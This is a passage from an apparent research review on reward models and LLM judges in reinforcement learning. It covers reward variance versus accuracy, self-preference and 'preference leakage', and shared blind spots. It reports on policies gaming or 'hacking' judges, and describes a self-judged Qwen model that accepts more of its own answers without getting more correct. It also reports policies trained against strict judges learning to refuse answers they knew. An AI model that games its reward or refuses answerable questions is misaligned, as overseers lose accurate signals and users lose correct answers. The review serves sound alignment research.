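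They tested the theory on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, with a strong public reward model standing in for human judgement. Five reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy but trained on different mixtures of comparisons, from none to all of them between the policy's own responses. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but had its score gaps compressed. The table shows four of the six:

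| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate models. Across the experiment, variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's true improvement after one pass over the prompts, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. The artificial perfect ranker lowers the accuracy correlation, and both correlations are imprecise because they come from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because policies trained against inaccurate models stop improving sooner and may get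 worse.

All five ordinary reward models shared the policy's starting checkpoint, so only their preference data made them better or worse for training the policy. Matching the data may therefore matter as much as matching the weights. Malik and colleagues' runs with Skywork pairs also suggest this. Those reward models had the same lineage as the policy but had trained on different prompts, and the policy ended 1 to 4 points lower than with the other Tülu-based models. Meta collected new comparisons from its latest chat models before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's responses change.

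In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model varied with the policy. This supports the claim that a reward model should be judged together with its policy. It doesn't support the claim that the two should be related, since, for example, none of the four reward models was built on Pythia.

Low reward variance or reward hacking could explain why the Llama-based reward models hardly improved the Tülu policy. If the policy's reward barely rose during training, the reward scores were probably too close together for it to learn much. If the reward rose while task scores stayed flat, the policy was exploiting faults in the reward model. Malik and colleagues report only task scores, from the best checkpoint in each run, so we can't tell which happened. Format is another possible explanation,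 as it was for Qwen3's reasoning mode, because Llama Instruct and Tülu were trained on chats with different markers around the text.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but that the highest-scoring one did not necessarily produce the best. *It Takes Two* (2024) compared the policy and reward model prompt by prompt and found that removing the data on which they disagreed improved reinforcement learning. Neither paper varied the reward model's lineage while holding the rest fixed.

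### A preference for related text

A reward model that shares the policy's lineage may also favour the policy's writing. Malik and colleagues tested this by having reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own base model, or that model's close relatives, slightly higher than the other groups did. All the groups ranked the same responses, so differences in quality can't explain this.

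The preference data had a similar effect. Reward models trained on the Tülu pairs, which include responses from the Tülu SFT model, favoured Tülu's text more than those trained on the Skywork pairs did. But the bias towards the base model's text remained within each dataset.

In reinforcement learning, the reward model's lean may do little harm. If it adds the same bonus to everything the policy writes, the differences in reward between the policy's responses stay the same, and so does the training. The bonus matters if it is larger for responses more typical of the base model, since it would then pull the policy back towards its original style, a little like a KL penalty. It matters more when someone uses the reward model to compare different language models, because then only some of the responses get the bonus.

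A judge can favour a policy even if the two never shared any weights. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a "student" on each set of responses, starting from a pretrained-only model, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. If GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini prefers that student in 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The preference leakage score for a pair of judges is the average of this excess for GPT-4o's student and the same measure for Gemini's.

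| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8% |

These figures come from one student model, Mistral 7B, and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama. Style seems to explain much of the leakage that did occur, since rewriting the responses to remove their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later test. Li and colleagues also found much less leakage, 5.2%, when the students learned from the judge's choices through DPO instead of imitating its responses, and DPO is closer to how a policy learns from a reward model.

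Studies of prompted judges disagree about how common self-preference is. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among judges for their own text. It also cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's text is probably predictable to related models, which could explain a preference like the one in Malik and colleagues' test.

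### Shared blind spots

The argument against starting both models from the same checkpoint is that a reward model can't correct a mistake it shares with the policy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the extreme case, in which a model judges its own answers. Qwen3 4B answered school mathematics questions in a format that left it no room to reason, judged the answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained with DPO on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

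If the cause were shared lineage, judges from other families should have caught the new errors. They caught only some of them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

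Llama accepted the fewest wrong answers, but Gemma ended up accepting even more than the model the policy had trained against. Using a judge from a different family therefore did not always help in this experiment.

Yue and Vance found the same with factual questions. At a strict threshold, judges from four laboratories rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama policies trained with these judges refused to name 89% to 98% of the former capitals they had known, and Qwen policies refused 53% to 82%. A Qwen judge did the most damage to both the Qwen and the Llama policy, so the harm to the Qwen policy isn't good evidence of a lineage effect. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because most of them rejected the same answers.

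*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture make more similar mistakes, but so do more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. A reward model from another family may therefore be less independent of the policy than it once was. Eisenstein and colleagues made the reward models in their ensembles somewhat more independent by varying only the pretraining seed, but all the models still shared several faults.

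Using a more accurate judge may limit judge hacking more than using one unrelated to the policy. Across 12 pairs of judge and policy, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that policies fooled more accurate judges less deeply (correlation −0.69). The gap in ability between judge and policy was a weaker predictor (−0.30), though 12 pairs are too few to distinguish the two predictors reliably.

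Zhou obtained a much larger improvement without changing the judge's weights. Telling the judge to recompute the answer left it accepting 72% of wrong answers, but making it commit to its own answer before using the policy's reduced this to 1%. The judge could solve most of the problems on its own. A generative reward model can also commit to its own answer first when a question has a definite answer. A reward model with a reward head has no such step, so it depends on what it has learned to recognise from its starting checkpoint and preference data.
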